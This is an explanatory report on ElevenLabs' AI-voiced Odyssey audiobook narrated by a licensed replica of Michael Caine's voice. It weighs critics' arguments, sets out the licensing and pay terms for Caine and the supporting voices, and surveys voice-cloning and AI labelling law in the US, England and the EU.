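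The authors' comments in the petition date from 2021 to early 2023, so they concern much earlier software. ElevenLabs advertised its *Odyssey* as the work of an AI voice and charged nothing for it, so the complaints about labels and savings don't apply here. Neither fact addresses the association's broader claim that oral storytelling is an art AI can never replicate.

### Critics of the performance

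Emily Wilson is more cautious and precise than the association. She told Alter that translation and other kinds of interpretation depend heavily on human judgement. She said a human narrator can develop a character's voice and the thinking behind it as the reading goes on, and she finds it hard to see how AI could do the same.

The argument rests on how much a text leaves open. In Book XIX, Penelope talks at length with a beggar who is really her husband. Scholars have long disagreed about whether she suspects it, but a narrator has to choose some way to read her lines. A narrator who decides that she half knows should let that affect how Penelope sounds in this scene and again in Book XXIII, when she hesitates to believe that Odysseus is home and tests him. Each line might sound fine on its own under either interpretation, but the connection between the scenes comes from somebody having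 thought about Penelope throughout the poem.

The poem's first line helps explain Wilson's comparison with translation. Homer calls Odysseus *polytropos*, roughly "of many turns", which Bryant translated as "sagacious" and Wilson as "complicated". Each choice commits the translator to a view of Odysseus. According to Kang, Meire also thinks an audiobook narrator is like a translator, a participant who leaves a mark on the work.

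ElevenLabs' recording does involve human judgement. Bryant interpreted Homer when he translated him, and four producers then spent six weeks shaping the audio. If one of them decided that Penelope half knows and chose takes to match, the thinking that Wilson asks for would be present, but it would come from the producer rather than the performer. Her remaining doubt would be whether someone can build a character by choosing among readings, or whether that takes a person who gives the reading.

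Verner thinks the recording lacks intention. He teaches his students that the words are the easy part and that a narrator's main task is to convey the subtext, or what is left unsaid. Even for a third-person novel, he has them decide who is telling the story, to whom, and why now.

One of Verner's colleagues struggled with a dry, technical book about a rare cancer until she read the acknowledgements and learned that the author's mother had died of it when the author was a child. Narrators rarely record the acknowledgements, so most listeners would never have known this. Verner once played a father whose son drowns at a pool party, and he let himself cry and kept reading.

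He accepts that a machine could perhaps imitate the unsteady breathing in that recording, but says it cannot imitate the imagination and memory behind it. His objection would apply even to a perfect imitation, so no listening test could refute it. Some people will find that a strength, because he values a relationship between reader and listener rather than a set of sounds. It also means that a listener moved by the replica could not hear what was missing.

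Ilan Stavans, the publisher of Restless Books, has a similar view. He compared AI narration to robots performing *Death of a Salesman*, telling Kang that they could pronounce every line but the performance would have no soul.

The writer Walker Larson objects to the recording on moral grounds. He holds that a narrator is a co-creator of the work, so a voice with no human narrator deceives the listener. His argument also needs the premise that when people hear a line read with grief, they normally believe someone understood the words and meant something by them. A synthetic voice invites that belief when it is false.

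The obvious reply is to label the recording, as ElevenLabs did, which corrects any mistaken belief about who read the book. The label may do less to change the experience of listening, because a person who knows the voice is synthetic can still spend hours responding as if Caine were speaking to them. But theatre audiences respond to an actor's tears while knowing nobody has died, and few feel deceived. Larson would have to explain why a labelled replica is different. The best available answer is probably that the actor, unlike the software, is trying to tell the audience something.

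Wilson would have less reason for doubt if a future replica's reading of Penelope reflected a consistent interpretation of her from Book I to Book XXIII. That improvement would give Larson more reason to object, because the voice would be more convincing even though no person would be speaking.

### Mendelsohn and adaptation

Daniel Mendelsohn cares about the sound of the poem at least as much as Wilson does. Penguin says his translation follows Homer line for line, in a long six-beat line with the metre, alliteration and assonance of the original. He might be expected to resent ElevenLabs' free recording because it competes with his own recording of his translation.

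He told Alter that Homer's works survived because "they keep having something to say to every new generation". People have adapted them again and again, including into fiction and film. He saw AI as one more new technology and asked, if it can bring out everything wonderful in the poem, "why not?"

His argument assumes that no single form of the *Odyssey* is the authentic one, so a new form doesn't betray the poem just by being new. Writing is an even better example of this than film. Once scribes had written the poem down, people no longer needed a performer, and most of its modern audience has read it silently in print. Few of these readers feel cheated by the lack of a voice. Larson could answer that a printed page, unlike the replica, doesn't imitate one.

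One weakness in the comparison is that adaptations normally have an adapter who changes the story. Stephen Fry retold the *Odyssey* in his own words, and Simon Armitage dramatised it for BBC radio. ElevenLabs says it has kept the full poem. If so, it has mainly changed who speaks the lines. That would make the recording closer to a performance than to an adaptation, which returns us to Wilson's question of whether a replica can give a performance. The *Odyssey* has also outlived plenty of bad adaptations, so its survival is little evidence of the quality of any particular one.

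Mendelsohn approves only if AI can bring out what is wonderful in the poem, and he doesn't claim that this recording does. Wilson finds it hard to see how AI could, so the two translators may disagree less than they first appear to.

Alter mentions a more practical hope alongside Mendelsohn's comments. People who would never buy a translation might try a free recording, or be curious to hear an AI Michael Caine. Even a mediocre reading could do some good if it led them to a better one.

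### The questions that divide them

All sides can agree that the *Odyssey* suits audio and that Caine licensed his voice. They part on four questions:

- Is the star's consent enough? ElevenLabs treats permission and payment as the basis of a legitimate recording. How much that justifies depends on what Caine agreed to, how much say he had in the result, and whether the people behind the supporting voices had comparable terms. Ballerini's objection concerns people whom nobody had to ask.
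- Does the law protect a copied voice, and must anyone tell listeners that they are hearing one? Caine polices misuse of his identity, and Meire wants narrators to own their replicas. Blank's appeal to the audience works only if the audience knows what it is judging.
- Can a replica perform a poem, or only read it aloud? Listeners can judge part of this by ear, including whether a character holds together over thirteen hours. They cannot hear whether anyone meant the words, which is what matters most to Verner and Larson.
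- Do licensed replicas take work from narrators? ElevenLabs points to books that would have had no audio edition, and Ballerini to books that would have had a human reader. Replicas could spread to both kinds at once, so the answer depends on how many of each they reach.

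## What Caine and the supporting voices agreed to

Neither Caine nor ElevenLabs has published their contract. The best evidence of its terms is ElevenLabs's published rules for licensing famous voices, the company's statements to reporters, and a few sentences from Caine. ElevenLabs did not name the people behind the 20 supporting voices in its release statement, but the terms on which people contribute voices to its library are public.

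### How the Iconic Marketplace works

ElevenLabs opened the Iconic Marketplace on 11 November 2025, the day it announced its agreement with Caine. AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches a new "Iconic Marketplace" for licensing AI generated celebrity voices* (2025) reported 28 voices at launch, which fits ElevenLabs' count of Caine and "over 25" others. Some belonged to living people, including Caine, Liza Minnelli and the singer Art Garfunkel. Others had to give permission on behalf of people who had died. Maya Angelou's estate approved the use of her voice, according to the technology news site CTech, and ElevenLabs works with CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of famous people and their estates.

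ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* now lists 39 voices. Only four belong to living people, while 22 belong to dead people and 13 to characters owned by the toy company Hasbro, such as Optimus Prime and Mr. Potato Head. Minnelli is no longer on the list. Her licence may have ended, or the page may be incomplete.

ElevenLabs promises that a rights holder has approved every voice. That approval is the same as the speaker's consent only when the speaker is alive and still controls the rights, as Caine presumably does. Angelou's estate holds the rights to her voice, and Hasbro can license Optimus Prime because it owns the character, although the robot's familiar voice came from an actor.

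A company, studio, agency or independent creator that wants to use one of these voices submits a request describing the project's format, purpose and audience. The rights holder reviews the request and may refuse it. If they accept, the two sides sign a licence that should set out the permitted uses, countries and duration. No one generates audio until the licence is signed, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*, which compares the arrangement to a talent agency. ElevenLabs warns that requests for high-profile people can take several weeks or longer.

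If a whisky company wanted Caine's replica for a six-month British radio advert, he could agree to that advert and still refuse a second one, or a German version of the first. But approving a project in advance doesn't necessarily give him any say over how the replica delivers the script. ElevenLabs offers licensees "full creative control" and invites them to direct every performance. Unless Caine's licence with the whisky company gave him the right to approve the finished advert, he might not hear it before it aired.

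### Three uses of Caine's replica

The marketplace rules cover projects by outside companies. ElevenLabs also uses Caine's replica for automatic narration in ElevenReader and used it for its own production of the *Odyssey*. Caine probably has a different degree of control over each of these three uses.

Caine has the most control over outside projects, because he or his representatives can turn down any request. ElevenLabs has not said how many requests he has received or refused. The deepfake study at York and Southampton may not have gone through the marketplace, but Caine clearly knew about and supported it, since he gave a statement about its aims.

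The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* distinguishes businesses that license voices from people who listen to content in the app. Nobody could ask Caine about every book that listeners choose for automatic narration, so he must have given general permission in advance. That permission may exclude some kinds of text, but ElevenLabs has not published any such limits for him.

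ElevenLabs' promise to customers that "every use is approved by the talent or their estate" is too broad. It can be true of marketplace licences, but it is true of automatic narration only if approving the app counts as approving everything people play in it.

On its marketplace, ElevenLabs passes companies' requests to rights holders, but for the *Odyssey* it was itself the company that wanted the voice. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Variety's reporting, said that Caine's agreement allows the firm to use the replica for commercial purposes. If the agreement is that broad, ElevenLabs may have needed no new licence for the audiobook, and asking Caine may have been a courtesy. If it follows the marketplace's rules, he had the right to refuse. The difference would also matter if ElevenLabs wanted to use the replica for another audiobook, such as the *Iliad*.

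### What Caine did for the audiobook

Accounts of Caine's part in the *Odyssey* audiobook appear to conflict. The Express Tribune reported that ElevenLabs says it consulted him and that he approved the use of his voice and the promotional materials. The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner’s AI-Generated Voice Used for ‘The Odyssey’* also reported that ElevenLabs consulted him and paid him. Walker Larson says Caine did nothing beyond licensing his voice.

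Larson is right about the performance, since nobody claims that Caine read a line for the recording, directed a scene or chose between takes. But Larson's statement is too strong if, as ElevenLabs says, Caine approved this particular book and its trailer, because that goes beyond the general licence he signed seven months earlier.

All the evidence that Caine was consulted seems to come from ElevenLabs. In his own launch statement, he does not describe doing any work on the recording. Still, it is reasonable to believe that he approved the project. He publicly put his name to it, and because he acts against unauthorised uses of his identity, he would probably have objected if he had not agreed to it.

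"Consulted" is much harder to interpret. It could mean one phone call about the choice of poem, or that the producers sent him chapters and revised any he disliked. The A.V. Club noted that Variety could not confirm whether Caine had heard the finished recording. If he approved the trailer, he presumably heard his replica in it, but a trailer contains very little of a thirteen-hour audiobook.

The approval ElevenLabs describes covers whether to use Caine's voice for this book and how to advertise it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that he approved individual readings. The producers could therefore decide how sly Odysseus's stories should sound, how long to pause before the Sirens sing and which takes to keep. They also chose the other voices, the music and the balance between them.

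An actor who reads a book in person can slow down, ask what a word means, or refuse to say a line, even if his contract doesn't mention these things. When a replica reads it, he has that kind of control only if his contract provides it, for example through a right to hear each chapter and reject a reading. ElevenLabs' public description of the marketplace includes no such right. Caine is famous enough to have negotiated one, but nobody has reported that he did.

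ElevenLabs has not disclosed how much it paid Caine or how it worked out the amount. It released the audiobook free, so there are no sales to pay a royalty on. Caine could have received a single fee for the licence, another fee for this production, or a payment for each listen.

### How the library pays its contributors

ElevenLabs took the character voices from its Voice Library, according to The Express Tribune. The library contains voices that users contribute and voices that the company supplies. ElevenLabs has also invited actors to license voices to it directly, under separate agreements whose terms it does not publish. AFP reports that the people behind the supporting voices earn money each time someone uses their voices, which suggests that users contributed them. If so, ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated in March 2026, applies to those voices.

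A contributor makes a fine-tuned replica of their own voice and shares it with the company's other customers. Their earnings depend on how many characters of text, including spaces and punctuation, those customers turn into speech with it. The rate varies with the customer's subscription and with the notice period, which is how long the voice stays available after the contributor withdraws it. The contributor earns nothing when customers on free plans use the voice.

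ElevenLabs no longer gives a standard rate on its page for prospective contributors, ElevenLabs' *Turn your voice into passive income*. An earlier version of the page put the ElevenLabs base rate at $0.03 per 1,000 characters and gave the example of a ten-minute script of about 9,000 characters, which would earn about $0.27. The current rate may be different, but this is the most recent figure the company has published. The calculation is:

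earnings = (characters generated ÷ 1,000) × rate per 1,000 characters

If one of the supporting voices read 50,000 characters of text from the *Odyssey*, a little under an hour of audio, the contributor would earn $1.50 at $0.03 per 1,000 characters. Payment is based on the number of characters a customer generates, so contributors are presumably paid for discarded takes too. If the producers generated every line three times, the contributor would earn $4.50.

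Neither amount would be paid out unless the contributor also earned money from other work. ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?* gives $10 as the usual minimum payout, and contributors must keep a paid subscription to receive one. A contributor whose voice read the entire poem, about 720,000 characters, would earn only around $22 for a single take of each line.

ElevenLabs may have paid more than this for the *Odyssey*. The audiobook's producers are not ordinary subscribers, and the addendum sets no rate for the company's own productions. Under the standard terms, contributors earn money when someone generates speech. The producers generated the audiobook's speech before release, so if those terms applied, contributors earned nothing more from later listens.

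With automatic narration, by contrast, contributors earn money for every 1,000 characters when a listener picks their voice to read a text. The person who voiced Calypso could therefore earn more from one listener who chose that voice for a long novel than from everyone who played the *Odyssey*.

Small payments can add up for a popular voice. ElevenLabs (2026) reported that contributors had earned over $22 million, twice the figure of six months earlier, and that more than 10,400 people were earning money on the platform. That is an average of roughly $2,100 each since payments began, but the earnings are probably very uneven. Among them, the audiobook producer Simon Patrick makes a full-time living from his voice, and the actor Jessica Anne Bogart has earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting. ElevenLabs chose both for a promotional article, so they are unlikely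 to be typical.

### What contributors can refuse

By sharing a voice, contributors authorise ElevenLabs to let other customers generate speech with it under the library's general terms. They do not approve individual projects. Nobody had to ask the person whose voice was used for Calypso whether they wanted to play her or minded appearing alongside a replica of Michael Caine, and they may not know that they are in the audiobook.

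Contributors can set some limits in advance. They can turn on live moderation, which checks customers' text for prohibited categories of content, though ElevenLabs does not guarantee it will catch everything. If a contributor turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add the voice after that. ElevenLabs' *Payouts* describes a separate switch that controls whether a voice is available in ElevenReader. The addendum has no similar switch for the company's conversational agents, for which contributors earn at most one cent a minute.

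ElevenLabs described these controls more generously in its article about the $22 million, which said that contributors choose which use cases to allow and what price tier to charge. The March addendum contains only a default rate. An older version let contributors set their own price, up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters, according to a stored copy of the ElevenLabs terms. At the maximum price, the 50,000-character part would have earned $10. The company can change the options on its website, so it may offer some that the addendum omits, but the addendum is the better guide to what contributors can insist on.

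A contributor can withdraw a voice at any time, subject to a notice period of up to two years, or none, that they chose when they shared it. Contributors can earn more by choosing a longer period, which gives those who need the money a reason to give up control for longer. They may lengthen the period later but not shorten it.

If a contributor with a 30-day notice period had withdrawn on 24 June 2026, the day after the *Odyssey* came out, customers who had already added the voice could have kept generating speech with it until 24 July. After that, they would have needed another voice for new speech. Withdrawal does not affect finished audio, so customers could have kept using what they had already made, and the contributor's lines would have stayed in the *Odyssey* permanently.

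ElevenLabs has much more freedom to end the arrangement. It can remove or rename a voice without notice, and it can suspend a contributor's payments at its discretion. Contributors also agree that neither the company nor its customers owe them any further royalties. ElevenLabs does not accept Illinois residents as contributors, probably because of the state's strict law on biometric data.

### How the terms compare with what unions want

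SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen actors, and Equity, its British counterpart, want performers to have these protections when a company makes a digital replica of them: consent to a specific use, pay tied to use, a time limit, and control over the replica after death. ElevenLabs does not mention a union agreement in its published terms for contributors, so the relevant terms are its own rules and Caine's private contract.

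| What the unions seek | Caine | Supporting voices, if users contributed them |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a specific use | Met for the *Odyssey*, according to ElevenLabs; apparently not met for automatic narration | Not met |
| Pay tied to use | Unknown; he was paid, but the basis is private | Met for generating speech, not for listening |
| A time limit | Unknown | Partly met; contributors can withdraw, but finished audio remains |
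| Control after death | Unknown | No provision in the addendum |

The biggest difference between Caine and the other voices is how specific their consent was. Caine could agree to Homer in particular, whereas the contributors gave permission for almost anything a paying stranger might type. For its own productions, ElevenLabs could get more specific consent cheaply, since it had only 20 voices to cast, by writing to each contributor, describing the part and offering a fee. It may have done this, but it has not said so.

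Another new scheme, the Human Consent Registry, lets people state whether AI tools may use their likeness, voice and movement before any company approaches them. Created by an organisation that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, it launched around the time of the audiobook. Its records are public and readable by software, but Smithsonian magazine noted that there is no clear way to enforce it yet. Registering a refusal would be useful to someone who wants no replica at all, but a performer who gave general consent would learn no more about the eventual project than they would through the Voice Library.

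The contributors' pay terms may be closer than Caine's to what the unions want, because their earnings rise with the amount of speech that customers generate. But pay tied to use can still be low, as the example of $1.50 for nearly an hour shows. A flat fee for Caine would not meet the unions' standard, but it could still be worth far more than a contributor earns in a lifetime.

A time limit on a voice replica can apply to making new speech, distributing existing speech, or both. The Voice Library's notice period limits only new speech. Caine's contract might require ElevenLabs to withdraw the *Odyssey* on a certain date, or it might let the company offer the recording forever. Marketplace licences are supposed to state how long they last, but they are agreements between Caine and outside companies, so they don't show how long ElevenLabs itself may use his replica.

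Caine is 93, so control of his voice after his death is a practical question. Most of the real people in the marketplace's catalogue are dead, and their estates or agents decide which projects to accept. Caine's heirs might take over his right to refuse projects, perhaps with instructions from him about what he would have refused to read. He might also have required ElevenLabs to delete the replica after his death. The addendum does not specify who could withdraw a Voice Library contributor's voice after the contributor's death, or who would receive the money if customers kept using it.

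## What the law protects, and what listeners must be told

Caine's contract binds ElevenLabs, but it cannot stop a stranger from copying his voice. Copying a voice has become easy. PYMNTS, citing the World Economic Forum, reports that cloning a voice requires 20 to 30 seconds of audio.

Suppose a small publisher clones Caine's voice from old television interviews, has the clone read Bryant's translation over newly generated music, and sells the thirteen-hour result online for $10 with the credit "Narrated by Michael Caine". It has no licence, and it copies nothing from ElevenLabs' recording. Caine's legal options depend on where he sues and, in some places, on whether the publisher labels the voice honestly.

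### Why copyright is little help

Copyright in a recording covers the particular sounds captured in it. If the publisher had uploaded ElevenLabs' audio file, ElevenLabs could have objected, though its claim would be stronger in England than in the United States. English law gives the copyright in a sound recording to whoever made the arrangements for producing it. American law requires a human author, so ElevenLabs would have to rely on its producers' creative choices, such as how they selected and arranged the takes.

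The publisher made a new recording, and Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows anyone to record new sounds that imitate an existing recording, however closely. The rule is much older than voice cloning. It lets a record company hire a soundalike band without infringing the copyright in the original recording. Bryant's translation is also free for anyone to use. The broadcasters who own the interviews might have a complaint about the copying done to make the clone, but Caine probably owns none of the interviews.

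Copyright law leaves this gap for a good reason. It protects finite works, such as one film or one reading of a poem. A copyright in the sound of a voice would cover every sentence anyone could make it speak, including sentences by other writers. Protection for a voice therefore has to come from other areas of law.

### California and the right of publicity

The most useful of these in America is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, face and voice. It comes from state law, so it varies across the country.

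The leading case on voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her representative refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, then hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought they were hearing her.

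The federal appeals court agreed with Ford that nobody can copyright a voice and that California's publicity statute, Civil Code section 3344, covered only the use of a person's actual voice. But it found that Midler had a claim under the state's common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Under that law, a seller may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

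Caine is an actor, but a court would probably extend the rule to him because his speaking voice is at least as recognisable as most singers' voices. The publisher chose the voice on purpose and profits from it. A label saying "AI imitation" would not protect the publisher, because Midler's claim rested on the taking of something valuable that belonged to her, whether or not listeners mistook the singer.

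Caine might also have a claim under section 3344, which would let him recover the publisher's profits and at least $750. It is unclear whether a clone counts as his actual voice. A human impressionist's performance clearly does not, but the output of a model conditioned on his recordings is harder to classify, because the model uses measurements of his real voice to generate sound he never made.

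The publisher's best defence is free speech. The *Midler* court accepted that the First Amendment protects many uses of a person's identity that have an informative or cultural purpose, and selling an audiobook of the Odyssey seems more cultural than selling cars, as Ford was doing in that case. In such cases California courts ask whether a new work transforms the celebrity's identity or merely reproduces it. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a state appeals court ruled against a video game company whose realistic avatars showed a rock band doing what it was famous for. A replica of an actor giving a performance seems closer to those avatars than to a parody or a biography, so Caine would probably win.

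Two newer California laws, both in force since 2025, would add little to Caine's case. One lets the heirs of a dead performer claim at least $10,000 for an unauthorised digital replica in a film or sound recording, but Caine is alive. The other makes a replica clause in a contract unenforceable if the replica would replace work the performer would have done in person, the clause does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. Caine presumably had a lawyer. Contributors to the Voice Library, who agree to open-ended uses by clicking through standard terms, look more like the people this law was meant for. But the law applies to contracts for personal or professional services, and ElevenLabs could argue that sharing a voice is a licence, not a service.

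### Tennessee

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which took effect in July 2024, fits this case better than any California law. Musicians and record companies campaigned for it, but it covers every individual. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The Act therefore avoids the question that complicates California's section 3344, which is whether a simulation counts as a person's voice.

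Caine would need to show that the publisher made his voice available to the public knowing he had not authorised it, but not that the publisher used the voice in an advertisement. The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news, criticism and parody, and the publisher would presumably raise the same free-speech defence there.

The act also covers makers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. A website offering only unauthorised celebrity clones would be liable. A general text-to-speech service probably would not be, even if the publisher had misused it to make the clone, because most of its customers use it for something else.

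### New York and the narrators' lawsuits

New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The law did not mention AI clones when voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage relied on it in *Lehrman v. Lovo*.

Both actors had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, Lehrman for $1,200 and Sage for $400. They said the buyers had told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. They later found the text-to-speech company Lovo offering voices named Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, which they alleged were clones of their own.

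In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their main claims under the Civil Rights Law go ahead, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. He read the Civil Rights Law's protection of a person's voice as covering a digital clone. He dismissed their trademark claims and, because of the soundalike rule in section 114(b), rejected the argument that the clones' new speech infringed copyright in the original recordings. He took the actors' allegations as true to decide whether they had a case, so he did not find that Lovo had done what they alleged.

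The Lehrman case is still the more important of the two for ordinary narrators, because New York's statute has no fame requirement. Midler won because millions of people knew her voice, while Lehrman and Sage were working actors whom most listeners could not have named.

In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware (*Vacker v. ElevenLabs*). They alleged that the company had used recordings of their audiobooks without permission to make two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam". Authors and a publisher joined the suit, alleging that ElevenLabs had bypassed the digital locks on the audiobook files. The parties settled in 2025, before the court decided whether the allegations were true, and kept the terms private.

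The settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the case helps explain why ElevenLabs now stresses consent so heavily when it talks about Caine, and why some narrators are slow to believe the company.

Early in 2026 David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, sued Google in California over the male voice in its NotebookLM software, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Greene says the voice imitates his, while Google says it hired a professional actor. Many people sound alike, so a claimant in Greene's position has to prove that the resemblance is more than coincidence. Caine would not have that problem with the imaginary publisher, because it put his name on the product. If it had advertised only "a distinguished London narrator", he would need emails, training files or a very convincing comparison of the voices.

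### A federal right, and a public register of refusals

The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law, would save Caine from working out which state's law suited him best. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the bill would give every individual a new intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make both producers and distributors of unauthorised replicas liable. If an audiobook used a replica of his voice without permission, Caine could pursue the publisher and perhaps also the shop that sold it.

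Sponsors reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the fourth time it had appeared in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee replaced the text, so descriptions of the May version may be out of date in places.

Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cited Politico. The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it a fifth time.

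The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Her concern applies less to a thirteen-hour commercial audiobook than to a short satirical clip, which a cautious website operator might remove without checking whether the law allowed it. Impressions of Caine are common in British comedy, and Steve Coogan and Rob Brydon compete over theirs in the television series *The Trip*. A comedian who made the same joke with software would need to be confident that the law's exceptions covered it.

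Performers who don't want to wait for Congress can enter a refusal in the Human Consent Registry, but Smithsonian magazine noted that nobody has a clear way to enforce it yet. Companies have not promised to honor the entries.

An entry in the register might still be useful as evidence, because liability under Tennessee's act and California's section 3344 depends on what the defendant knew. If Caine had registered a refusal and the publisher's software had checked the register, the publisher could hardly claim to have thought he didn't mind. The publisher could avoid this argument by never checking, and no court appears to have considered it yet.

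### England

English law may matter even if Caine sues in America. When Ginger Rogers sued in New York over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, the federal appeals court treated her right of publicity as a kind of personal property and applied the law of Oregon, where she lived. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), another federal appeals court denied the estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, a right of publicity under California law, because she had lived in Britain, which recognised no such right after death. Caine's heirs could face the same obstacle, and a New York court might apply English law to a claim by Caine himself.

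English law gives people no general right in their own image or voice. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2015 in Rihanna's case against the clothes shop Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it. She still won, through an old claim called passing off.

Passing off protects a trader's customers from being misled. Caine would have to show that he has goodwill, meaning a reputation that attracts customers; that the publisher misrepresented its product as his or as approved by him; and that this damaged him. Rihanna had worked with fashion brands before, and the judges accepted that some shoppers would think she had approved the shirt. The racing driver Eddie Irvine had won on similar grounds in 2002, after a radio station altered a photograph to show him holding a radio marked with the station's name.

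In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim asked the English courts to stop Heinz from broadcasting commercials in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused an immediate injunction and left open whether imitating a voice could be passing off, although the first judge thought it would be a grave defect in the law if a company could freely exploit someone's voice for profit.

Under English law, a publisher that credited an unauthorised AI imitation as "Narrated by Michael Caine" would almost certainly lose, because it would have told buyers something false about what they are paying for. If the cover instead said "Read by an unauthorised AI imitation of Michael Caine", few buyers would believe that he had read or approved the book, and most of the claim would disappear. The same label would make little difference in California or Tennessee. English law therefore protects Caine's voice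 rather badly, though it protects his audience fairly well from being misled.

He could also turn to trade mark or data protection law. ElevenLabs prints a trade mark symbol after his name, though the symbol alone does not show that he has registered it. If he has registered it for audiobooks, he could object to the publisher using it to sell one. He could also rely on data protection law, because recordings of an identifiable living person are personal data and the publisher needed a lawful basis for processing them. He would not have to show that anyone was confused, but English courts have had little chance to test this argument on voice clones.

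In a consultation on copyright and AI that closed in February 2025, the British government asked whether existing law gave people enough control over digital replicas and raised the possibility of a new personality right. This would be a large legal change, because judges have repeatedly declined to create such a right. Parliament would have to decide how it applied to impressionists, biographers and the dead.

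### The European Union

The EU has no single right in a person's voice either, but many member states protect personality in national law. Germany offers a close parallel to Caine's case. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German, for using an AI voice that sounded very much like Lehmann's in two videos. The sum was an estimate of what a licence would have cost. The court treated the software's imitation much as it would have treated a human impersonator's. On this approach Caine could recover a reasonable fee for thirteen hours of narration, which for him would be much more than €4,000.

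Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial. This duty also applies to companies outside the EU if they intend people there to hear the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a label does not excuse a breach of personality rights or data protection law, so the publisher would need both a label and Caine's permission.

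Caine, like anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rule, can complain to a national authority, but the authority would not award him anything. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a publisher with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000.

### Two credits for one recording

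ElevenLabs had Caine's permission, so for its own *Odyssey* only the labelling is in question. The credit on the release page is "Narrated By Sir Michael Caine's™ AI Voice". The credit in the app listing is "Narrated by Sir Michael Caine™", both under the title and in the table of details. The words "official AI voice replica" appear in the listing only in the sixth of the description's seven sentences.

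The first credit is accurate, but the second, taken literally, is false because Caine did not narrate the book. Many listeners will have known this from the publicity, but someone who found the recording while browsing the app might not.

Whether this difference matters under Article 50 depends on the definition of a deepfake. The AI Act defines one as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission assesses that appearance as a whole, including the setting and the audience's expectations, and does not require intent to deceive. It is enough that the content would mislead part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or elderly people.

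In an example very similar to the *Odyssey*, the Commission says that replicated voices for fictional characters, including in audiobooks, are not deepfakes "when there is no deception as to the identity of the narrators". The 20 supporting voices clearly fit this description. Caine's replica is the narrator, so whether it fits depends on what ElevenLabs tells people. The release page doesn't deceive anyone, but the app listing misleads listeners about the narrator's identity if they read only the credit.

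Even if the recording counted as a deepfake, ElevenLabs would have a lighter duty, because the *Odyssey* is obviously fiction. The company would still have to disclose the AI voice, but in a way that did not spoil the work. A spoken sentence before Book I would surely be enough for most listeners, and so would the wording on the release page if it also appeared in the app. The description in the app listing is less likely to be enough. The Commission does not accept information that people can easily miss, such as small print in terms of use or details buried in menus. The description is more visible than either, but it doesn't mention the AI voice until its sixth sentence, and many people press play before reading that far.

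Companies do not have to go back and label deepfakes they generated before 2 August 2026, so ElevenLabs does not have to label its *Odyssey*, which it released on 23 June. The Commission still encourages companies to label older deepfakes, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* suggests that doing so may be best practice where transparency concerns are likely. The exemption would not cover an *Iliad* made with the same replica now.

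Article 50 also requires companies that supply generative AI to put a machine-readable mark in its output, so that software can detect where it came from. An amending law, which the law firm Cobalt dates to 27 July 2026, postponed several other parts of the AI Act but kept the August start date for Article 50. It gave systems already on the market, including ElevenLabs' older models, until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. This account closes three days after that deadline, on 5 December. Platforms and researchers can use the mark, but listeners learn nothing from it, so the Commission does not accept it as a substitute for a label.

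Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with both duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, about two weeks before the audiobook came out.

American rules are looser. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a false narrator credit could count as one if it influenced what people bought. That is harder to argue for a free book whose description discloses the replica. California's AI Transparency Act, which state lawmakers rescheduled for August 2026, requires large providers to embed hidden marks in AI audio and give users the option of adding a visible or audible label. New York now requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but the rule exempts audio advertisements and covers only invented performers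 who aren't recognisable as a real person, which excludes a replica of Caine.

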